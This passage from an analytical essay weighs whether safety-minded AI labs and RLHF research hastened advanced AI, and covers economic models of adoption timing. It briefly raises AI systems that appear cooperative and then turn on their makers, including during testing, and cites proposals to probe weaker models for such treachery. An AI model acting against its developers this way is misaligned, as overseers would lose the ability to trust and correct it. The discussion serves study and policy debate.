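Even a company that used all its chips to train a model could run many copies of it afterwards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, a word or part of a word, that the model learns from. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a company trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could therefore write 60 trillion tokens in the next 100. If a copy doing a researcher's job writes a million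 tokens a day, that is enough for 600,000 copies. Real systems are less efficient, but even a hundredth of that number would be 6,000 researchers working around the clock. Shulman and Sandberg thought that if hardware was the last obstacle to human-level AI, the first such system would leave little computing power for further copies. That looks wrong for today's kind of AI, because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy.

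### Whether scarce chips would still slow a takeoff

A better defence of OpenAI's argument is that if all those copies worked on AI research, they would need computers for their experiments, and more copies would not help much once the computers were fully occupied. Kaplan emphasises algorithms but still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through this objection with a standard formula from economics. In a simple version, let L be the amount of research labour and C the computing power for experiments, and set both to 1 today. The pace of software progress is then

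R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and the supply of AI researchers grows without limit, the term containing L approaches zero and R approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Software could then improve at most about 30 times as fast as it does now, no matter how many researchers there were or how clever they were.

In this formula the ceiling rises in proportion to computing power. After a four-year delay, the ceiling would be about 1,250 times today's pace with 39 times as much hardware, but only about 90 times today's pace with 2.9 times as much. This is the clearest way scarce chips could slow takeoff, and it supports Altman's second step. But the result depends heavily on ρ, which nobody knows well. If ρ is −0.1 instead, the ceiling is already 1,024 times today's pace with today's hardware, so scarcity offers little protection.

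AI has begun to do some of this research, so research labour is growing quickly, though it is far from unlimited. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Several teams had also stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems, because AI agents now did much of that work. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and people still set the research priorities.

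### OpenAI as a buyer of chips

OpenAI had argued that AGI would be safer if it arrived while computing power was scarce, but it later tried to increase the supply of computing power. In February 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand global chip production. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years.

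The company also said that Stargate would secure American leadership in AI and create hundreds of thousands of jobs. In a February 2025 essay, described in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025), Altman said he wanted everyone on Earth to benefit from AGI, and suggested giving each person a "compute budget". That September he argued that a world short of computing power might have to choose between using AI to cure cancer and using it to teach every student. These reasons for wanting more chips don't explain why the danger he associated with plentiful hardware in 2023 had become acceptable.

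One reader took the fundraising as evidence that Altman's 2023 argument was a rationalisation of what he wanted to do anyway. A more charitable interpretation is that OpenAI isn't creating an overhang, which is hardware that nobody has yet put to use for advanced AI, because it uses its chips as soon as it gets them. Each new data centre leads to a somewhat better model or to more users, and society adjusts as it goes. On this view, steady growth in both chips and models is acceptable because it avoids a sudden jump, which is the main concern.

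That answer may be right about the years before AGI, but it means losing the protection that scarce computing power was supposed to provide afterwards. Chips used to serve customers can later be used to run AI researchers. The more chips OpenAI and its rivals install, the larger H will be when a model good enough to replace their staff appears. Someone who fully accepted the 2023 reasoning would want to develop the software early while delaying the chips, and would therefore support limits on chip production. Altman's proposal to limit the growth of computing power for new models was a step in that direction, but it would not have limited the number of copies a developer could run.

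### Coordination, incentives and the first step

Critics also questioned the claim that short timelines make coordination easier. One forum reader thought this might be true, but only if developers used the time to coordinate. The reader believed that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race, so OpenAI had both shortened the timeline and made agreement harder. The reader thought the company had taken some useful steps, but none strong enough to make up for that. Another reader replied that OpenAI had described delaying GPT-4's release to avoid speeding up its competitors, which suggests that it didn't treat a shorter timeline as a goal in itself.

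In his essay *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared the statement to one ExxonMobil might make about climate change. In it, the oil company would say that it cares deeply, has listened to the leading environmentalists and will do all they ask once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be touched and still notice that the company keeps drilling. OpenAI likewise promised to slow down at a later stage, which it would have to recognise while its investors and rivals pressed it to continue.

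A motive to believe something doesn't make it false, and one reader who thought Altman was biased about timelines was still unsure that he was wrong. Part of the argument also doesn't depend on the claim about hardware. If researchers learn about safety mainly by working with capable models, gradual release has some value regardless of how many chips exist. Goertzel made a similar point in his review when he proposed testing less capable AIs for treachery, to find out when a system that seems cooperative turns on its makers. But a developer can run such tests without being the first to build the next model. Altman's own standard was that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, so an early start meets it only if it advances safety more than capabilities.

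## Safety-minded companies and safety research that may have sped up AI

The main objection to the early-start argument is that people who begin early to manage a danger may mostly bring it closer. For example, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who feared what advanced AI might do, and all three built some of the world's most capable systems. Some of their safety research also made AI more useful, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers.

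### DeepMind and the hope of a single team

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. According to TIME, its mission was to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. But in 2011 Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered germ, and he has led the company's technical safety team. He also thought that abstract work on safety would be shaky until people had a concrete idea of how AGI would work, a view that gives people worried about AGI a reason to start building it.

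Hassabis hoped to gather the best AI developers in a single team, an idea people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. *Book review* recounts this in discussing *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about him. With no close rival, such a team could stop when its systems became dangerous. *DeepMind*, a set of excerpts from the company's podcast, includes his idea of pausing development so that researchers could prove things mathematically.

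The plan depended on other strong teams staying out, and early signs suggested they might not. In 2012 a start-up called Vicarious raised $15 million for work on general AI. A forum post, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, imagined this setting off $450 million of similar investments over ten years. If a third of that money went to basic research, it would fund about 1,500 person-years of work with no strong incentive to make the result safe. Actual investment turned out to be far higher.

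DeepMind started early on safety but was slow to produce much research on it. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 that the company hired its first safety researcher in about 2013. The researcher had already published on the subject but would work only part-time, because he feared that giving up his other research would hurt his career. Legg says that DeepMind always had a safety group, though the group can't have done much in the company's first three years. He also thinks, plausibly, that the company gave the subject some credibility when "AGI" was a fringe term.

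### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would be a second such project in addition to the one Hassabis had wanted.

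Like the early-start argument, Altman's reasoning assumed that someone will build the technology sooner or later. But while Drexler wanted an early project because it would be slow and would get people's attention, Altman wanted to change who got there first, which a team can't do by going slowly.

Safety was part of the plan for OpenAI from the beginning. In June 2015 Altman wrote that it should be a "first-class requirement", and in November he proposed that staff would need the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The founding statement, reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), promised to spread AI as widely as was safely possible and noted that a non-profit had no need to earn a return. AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) quotes the statement's last argument, that because nobody could predict when human-level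 AI would come within reach, the world would need a leading institution that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

Musk later gave a more personal account when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that he said AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's founding to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", apparently for minding whether machines replaced people. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that after two hours the jury found he had sued too late, so the court did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The emails are probably better evidence of motive than the testimony, because their writers were not preparing for a trial, although opponents in a lawsuit chose which ones to release.

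DeepMind's founders did not see OpenAI as an ally in safety. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's company. According to Mallaby, Hassabis believed that they had listened to his plans at that meeting and then used them to "double-cross him".

### Salaries, chips and billions of dollars

In the emails, OpenAI's founders compared themselves with their rivals almost every time they discussed money. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce much more than $100 million in funding, so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not give. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI. The next day OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary from $175,000 to $275,000.

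By February 2016 one recruit was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in shares. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI must hire the best people or "get whipped". Bidding for the same few researchers mostly moves them between employers, but high pay also draws more people into a field over time. OpenAI also gave researchers who disliked Google somewhere else to do the same work.

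Computing power then became a bigger expense than people. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, asked to expand its cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and expected to spend exponentially more on hardware every year. He wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". According to OpenAI's timeline (2024), the founders concluded in 2017 that they needed billions of dollars. Musk left the board in early 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control, and that December he told them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. By March 2019, less than four years after OpenAI was founded, competition had ended its freedom from investors. That month it created a company with capped profits so that it could raise more capital, as Brockman and Sutskever explain in *The OpenAI Mission*.

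In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race. In the same email he described a plan for OpenAI to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of them had helped show in 2019 that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data, and then led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that powerful systems might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and that competition might lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems.

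The essay argues that safety researchers need "frontier" models, the most capable of their day. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also have to see how a method changes as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, only people who work with them can produce compelling evidence of the danger. Anthropic says that in the worst case, where nobody can make such systems safe, its job would be to "sound the alarm".

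This last role is the closest any of the three companies comes to the early-start argument. But the evidence would come from models that were already nearly dangerous, when little time was left. The company giving the warning would also lose its own business if people acted on it.

Anthropic admits that safety research might hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research without releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in February 2023 Google and Microsoft announced their own chatbots within a day of each other. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic opened Claude to customers. Musk started another competitor, xAI, the same month. Anthropic had held Claude back for more than six months. Releasing it earlier might have started the AI boom, which began anyway, so Anthropic's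 restraint may have delayed the boom by those months at most.

### What the companies can point to, and the case against them

Anthropic's work on standards is the best evidence of its influence. In its 2023 essay, the company promised to commit publicly not to develop models beyond certain capabilities unless it could meet matching safety standards. It published the first such policy that September. A month later, Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that DeepMind had been thinking about similar ideas but found them hard to make concrete. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted such policies, and the promises made at the South Korean summit and the laws in California and New York came later. A university or campaign group could have proposed the same rules, but companies can't easily call a rule unworkable when a competitor already follows it.

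The companies also gave the warnings more authority. The heads of all three signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and legislators might have paid less attention if only philosophers had signed. But the industry also supplies a growing share of witnesses at congressional hearings, which lets companies oppose rules as well as support them.

Critics think the companies created much of the danger they warn about. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Legg that people had started all three companies to speed up safety, but may have sped up capabilities far more. Legg agreed that DeepMind had accelerated capabilities, perhaps "a bit", but said much of the work would have happened before long anyway. He noted that others had produced ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that drew investors to the field. Some critics say Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe the company would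 not push the frontier forward, and that the company then pushed it forward in 2024 with Claude 3 Opus.

The second and third safety-minded companies were founded because each group decided it could not rely on the existing builders, which suggests that having safety-minded builders was not enough. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and that they feared Musk might do the same. These people shared a fear of AI but did not trust one another, so each new safety-minded company became another competitor.

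It is harder to say how much the competition sped up AI, though the companies' effect on when products appeared is clearer than their effect on discoveries. Google was already funding DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 and released it to the public only under pressure from OpenAI.

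### How human feedback made models more useful

A language model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF gives it a different target. People look at pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, r, so that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

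Equal scores mean people are equally likely to choose either answer, and a two-point lead for A means they would choose A about 88 percent of the time. The developers then adjust the main model until its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The reward model can score many more answers than people have time to read.

Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI because he thought any simple plan for controlling AI would involve people judging what a system does. He expected the simple version to fail eventually, since people can't always tell a good action from one that only looks good, but he wanted to reach the harder methods that would build on it. OpenAI and DeepMind produced the 2017 paper together, and Legg and Amodei both co-wrote it. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons,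 which took a person less than an hour to make.

In 2019 OpenAI finished its first project applying the method to language models. In January 2022 it introduced InstructGPT, which it had trained on example answers written by people as well as people's comparisons of answers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so a method that came from safety research had made a model more useful to its readers than a much larger one. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way ten months later.

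### Christiano's estimate and Habryka's reply

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, written shortly after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano (2023) tried to estimate how much harm he had done. He "wildly" guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

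He gave several reasons for so low a number. Developers could have achieved nearly the same result by training models to imitate good answers. Others would have adopted RLHF once it became profitable, and safety researchers were a small part of the field. He also thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated the models for longer and then rushed to catch up, which is a version of the overhang argument. As for RLHF's benefits, he believed that nobody could study the harder problems productively until it existed. Anthropic agrees on this point and says that its later method, Constitutional AI, would not have been possible without RLHF.

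Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, disagreed strongly. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it easy for many people to use, and because the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

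Each side had some evidence. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on answers that people rated highly and the other with full RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its first users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others replied that poor training data could explain its behaviour, since earlier models without RLHF had been better behaved in some respects. More usefully, one commenter pointed out that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a model responds to hostile users. A large company can't sell a chatbot that embarrasses it, so the commercial value of RLHF may have come mostly from preventing bad answers.

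They resolved part of the dispute by comparing definitions. Habryka was counting all AI spending, including large companies' internal spending, and put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is only 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted this and estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and worried that it had brought in large companies that would be less careful than the existing laboratories.

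### Who would have done it otherwise, and how much later

An estimate of this kind needs a guess about when somebody else would have done the same thing. Suppose that a release sets off a boom that makes progress k times as fast, and that without it another release would have set off the same boom d weeks later. During those d weeks the field would have moved at its old pace and fallen (k − 1)d weeks' worth of old-pace work behind. At the new pace it would take (k − 1)d/k weeks to make that up. The release therefore brings arrival forward by

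d × (1 − 1/k) weeks.

Christiano thought that GPT-4, which came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, would have woken people up if ChatGPT had not. The first row of the table uses that delay.

| Delay before someone else sets off the boom | Boom makes progress 10% faster | 50% faster | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 weeks | 1 week | 5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 1 year | 5 weeks | 17 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 3 years | 14 weeks | 52 weeks | 78 weeks |

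With a 15-week delay, Christiano's range of one to four weeks implies a boom that speeds up progress by about 7 to 36 percent. Habryka's lower figure of 8 weeks requires the rate of progress to more than double. His upper figure of 16 weeks is impossible with this delay, however large the boom, so he must have expected the alternative to come later or to set off a smaller boom with fewer companies.

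The delay may be short for a single product and much longer for a whole company. Once OpenAI existed and had trained GPT-4, a public chatbot was only months away. If OpenAI had never existed, Google might have kept its chatbot private for years. Assuming a three-year delay and 50 percent faster progress, founding OpenAI would have brought AGI a year closer. Legg's observation that good ideas are often "in the air" is a fair defence of publishing a paper a few months before a rival, but a weaker defence of founding a company, because few organisations could spend billions of dollars on an uncertain idea.

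The guess also depends on whether we imagine one person absent or a whole group. Christiano expected that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened to an argument against the work. He wanted examples from organisations with no connection to Christiano, and the only other laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. Habryka's reply is strong because a group can be hard to replace even when each of its members is easy to replace. If each member says that a colleague with the same motives would have done the work anyway, nobody counts the effect of the group.

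### Weighing the safety benefit

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they would not have. Christiano replied that the main effect of any scientific work is to make things happen sooner, and that any harm must be weighed against the benefit.

His reply can be made more exact. Suppose that without the early work, AI progress would have been slower by a fraction f, and safety research slower by a fraction w, until someone else did the work d years later. Doing it early costs the world about f × d years before AI arrives and gains w × d years' worth of safety research, so the net gain is

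(w − f) × d.

If d is one year, f is 2 percent and w is 10 percent, the early work adds the equivalent of about four weeks of safety research. If f and w are swapped, it subtracts about four weeks. If d is four years, both effects are four times as large, with the same sign. Who else would have done the early work therefore affects how much it mattered, but whether it was good or bad depends on whether it helped safety research more than it helped everything else.

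The calculation leaves out factors that could matter more than those it includes. It assumes that a week of safety research is equally valuable whenever it happens, and it omits the lost time for making laws and treaties when AI arrives sooner. It also assumes that the same consequences would have followed later. If the early work starts a race that would otherwise never have happened, a smaller d doesn't reduce the harm. On the other hand, if a purely commercial team had developed RLHF and never shared it, safety researchers might have gone without it for much longer than d.

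Christiano's most damaging concession is that the years gained by starting early were worth less than he had expected, because the models he needed did not exist yet. He had hoped to move quickly from RLHF to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He expected these methods to start working with fairly small models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up work did not do well even with GPT-3, so he could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited small models.

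He thinks the best argument that safety researchers did harm concerns their part in training large language models. The people who led GPT-3 and later founded Anthropic did that work. It probably had a much larger f than RLHF did, but nobody in the exchange tried to estimate it.

### An argument that suits the people who make it

The early-start argument is convenient for anyone who already wants to build advanced AI, because it lets them see an interesting and well-paid job as a public service. Häggström, who used a similar defence for his own research, admitted that he might be deluding himself, and he had far less money at stake than the founders of these companies.

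Altman seems to have recognised the problem in 2015. He first planned to pay OpenAI's researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their gains would not depend on what they built. He wrote that this "should eliminate some of the conflict". In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions during the negotiations over control. Although both men believed the future of humanity was at stake, they had been ready to put off the question of who would control AGI because they expected to own a good share of the company.

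In *Anthropic*, a note on the 2023 essay, Matuschak complains that the essay never discusses the incentives of founders, funders or staff. He argues that all of them will face enormous pressure to accelerate, so a company that promises to resist that pressure should explain how. The essay does concede that Anthropic's work may bias its forecast of rapid progress. This is a smaller admission, because the forecast could be right even if the company's reasons for joining the race were wrong.

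Bias is easiest to detect when people count harms and benefits by different rules. A founder who says the company did no harm because rivals would have built the same models anyway can't also claim full credit for safety research that rivals might have done. Habryka accused defenders of RLHF of a similar inconsistency. He said they had argued both that their work was important because it might not otherwise happen and that it was harmless because it would happen anyway. Christiano denied having said that it would never happen otherwise, and his own view is consistent because he counts both the harm and the benefit as effects of making things happen sooner. Altman was less careful in the founding emails, where he assumed that someone would build AGI whatever he did, but that his own project could change who built it and how.

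Anthropic kept Claude from the public in 2022, when releasing it might have made the company famous. Giving up that chance is better evidence of sincerity than any essay. But Anthropic released Claude once a competitor had taken the lead, and the emails contain no case in which OpenAI's founders responded to a rival's progress by deciding to spend less. Critics have interests too, and Musk was running a competing company when he accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

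## Models of when to go ahead and when to wait

The founders of the AI companies had money and reputations at stake when they decided how fast to go. Economists can set those interests aside by working out what pace a planner would choose if they wanted only what is best for society. The result depends heavily on how people find out that a technology is dangerous. The early-start argument is an extreme case, since steps 3 and 4 imply that society learns almost nothing until somebody makes a serious attempt to build the technology.

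### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the danger of a new technology simply as time passes. Their model economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. A sector that is using it when the disaster happens may be unable to switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

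Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and suppose that if it is coming, it strikes at a rate of λ a year. Each year without a disaster is then mild evidence of safety, and μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). If μ starts at 50 percent and λ is 10 percent, μ falls to about 27 percent after ten years without a disaster and 12 percent after twenty.

A sector should switch once its gain this year exceeds the loss it risks this year:

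gain > μ × λ × η × L,

where η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back and L is everything it would lose from then on if it were stuck. Sectors with little to lose should switch first, and the others should follow as μ falls. The best path is therefore gradual. It typically starts slowly and speeds up only when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Less obviously, a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption. Suppose the new technology is now twice as productive as the old one, so a sector producing 1 unit a year would gain 1 more by switching. The chance of a disaster this year is 1 percent. If one happened, half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be twice their output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future at 5 percent. If the new technology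 improves by 3 percent a year, the expected loss is about 0.67 units, which is less than the gain, so the sector should switch. If it improves by 4 percent, the expected loss is about 1.17 units and the sector should wait, even though the technology is just as productive and as likely to cause a disaster today as in the first case.

Faster growth in a new technology favours waiting for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage, so faster improvement makes a future disaster worse. And most of the value of a fast-growing technology lies far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of it. Faster growth also increases the new technology's lead over the old one, which favours switching, but Acemoglu and Lensman prove that this effect can outweigh the other two only in the early years.

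Private firms switch too soon in this model if they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order, since a social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, regulators can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster becomes unlikely.

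### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different conclusion by changing one assumption. In his main model, society discovers harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He calls the kind of learning described above "lab learning", because it doesn't require putting the technology to use. Lab learning works well for drugs and building materials, but it may not reveal what happens when AI changes how millions of people behave. In schools, for instance, generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder, or it might give them new ways to learn.

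In a simple example with two periods, using the technology brings a benefit of 10 per period. There is a 40 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 30 per period. The average result of one period's use is therefore 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2, so a planner who had no way to learn whether the technology is harmful would never use it.

Now suppose that using the technology in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and that the planner can then stop. The average payoff in the first period is −2. There is a 60 percent chance that the technology is safe, in which case the planner continues and gains 10 in the second period. Otherwise the planner stops and gets 0, so the second period averages 6 and the total is 4. A planner who waits has learned nothing by the second period, still declines to use the technology, and gets 0, so going ahead is better.

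If the planner learns the truth over time whether or not they go ahead, going ahead is still worth 4. Waiting is better because it avoids the loss in the first period and still brings the same 6 in the second.

| How society learns | Can it stop later? | Value of going ahead now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| By use | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| By use | No | −4 | 0 |
| By waiting | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| By waiting | No | −4 | 6 |

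When the planner can't stop, going ahead loses 2 on average in each period and learning the truth does not help, so waiting is better no matter how society learns.

The planner could also try the technology in part of the economy first. If the chance of harm is 35 percent, one period's use still loses 0.5 on average. But if the planner starts with a little under half the economy and expands only if no harm appears, the total is about +1, even though the part that adopted early can never switch back. Gans finds that learning by use makes optimists more cautious about an irreversible technology, but can lead pessimists to try it sooner. When adoption is reversible, learning by use favours faster adoption for both, unless the planner is so pessimistic that the experiment isn't worth running.

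He also considers what a government can do to limit harm after discovering it. Spending on computer security or retraining makes early use less dangerous, and can also make learning by use less necessary, because less depends on finding the harm quickly. He suggests supporting several designs of AI, so that people can switch if the dominant one proves harmful. The replacement of encryption after 2016 depended on having such alternatives.

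### From adoption to research

Both models concern how quickly people adopt a technology, and neither is enough to determine when research on it should start. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves at a fixed rate no matter how few sectors use it, so research can proceed at full speed even if adoption is slower.

The distinction between research and adoption may not apply to superintelligence, because a system that can act against its makers during testing is dangerous to build even if no one else adopts it. Building it may also be impossible to reverse. Learning by use works only if people survive the harm and can respond to it, so it is sensible for chatbots that mislead students but a very bad way to find out whether a superintelligence will kill everyone. Gans is mainly concerned with jobs, misinformation and computer security, and says that fears of catastrophe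 mostly concern general AI rather than today's systems.

Developers can still learn from weaker systems whose failures people survive, which makes a gradual approach attractive. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses one that covers development as well as use. In its model, people learn both by scaling a technology up and by letting time pass, and nobody can scale it back down. The company that controls the technology may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more than society does if things go well or suffers less if they go badly.

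Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, in which a regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns and however strongly it leans toward risk. Part of the reason is that a company that leans toward risk will go slower than the limit only if it sees a good reason for caution, and society would then want it to slow down too. If the number of technology levels is finite, this is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

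The result still holds if the work of safety researchers and lawmakers can reduce the danger. But the regulator must be able to measure the level of the technology and stop the company from exceeding the cap. The model has one company and one regulator, so it leaves out the race between countries that might make such a cap impossible to enforce.

The early-start argument then depends on which kind of learning applies to preparation. If society could learn only from a serious attempt to build a technology, Gans's reasoning would support an early attempt, provided people could stop the attempt. The warnings about mirror bacteria and quantum computers came from study, which is closer to lab learning. In those cases, the better course is to fund the study and hold back the technology. The public's reaction to ChatGPT looks more like learning by use.

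### Forty years against 1,400

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. Bostrom said in his 2014 book that this perspective strengthens the case for speed, and he now quantifies that argument. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day without it.

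His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

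(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The high figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33 percent. This is a large drop, though 33 percent is still a very large risk. The calculation also treats a year at the end of a very long life as being as valuable as one of the next 40, an assumption that Bostrom relaxes later in the paper.

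### How long to wait

Launching now and never launching are not the only options, since safety research may reduce the risk while people wait. In Bostrom's timing model, the probability of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a constant proportion each year, so that

p(t) = p₀e^(−rt).

Waiting has a cost, because people continue to die at the present rate, m₀ = 1/40 a year. After a successful launch the rate would be m₁ = 1/1,400. His formula for the best date amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

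p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, p* is about 19 percent. At that level, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. About 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and roughly four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so about 2 percent of people would die because of the delay. Once the risk is below p*, waiting would cause more deaths than it prevents.

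The delays below are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column gives p* for each rate of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Risk low enough to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
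| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does so because the work is soon finished. Long delays are best when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow but still useful.

Some of these results change greatly if people value future years less than present ones. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the table is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because the centuries that superintelligence might add then count for much less, while death in the near future counts almost as much as before. Where the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the same discount lengthens the best delay only from 9.4 years to 11.3.

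Bostrom also tries a version in which life after a successful launch is twice as good, future years count for less, and each extra year of life adds a little less value than the last. With an initial risk of 50 percent falling by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 20.6 percent. Assuming that people are moderately averse to risk therefore doesn't change the general result.

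### Moving fast, then pausing

The timing model's least realistic assumption is that safety progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom expects researchers to make only moderate progress before general AI exists, because they don't have the system they most need to understand. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers run out of easier problems.

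He therefore divides time into the years before the system is available and a possible pause before it is fully deployed. In one scenario, general AI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. The risk then falls by 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

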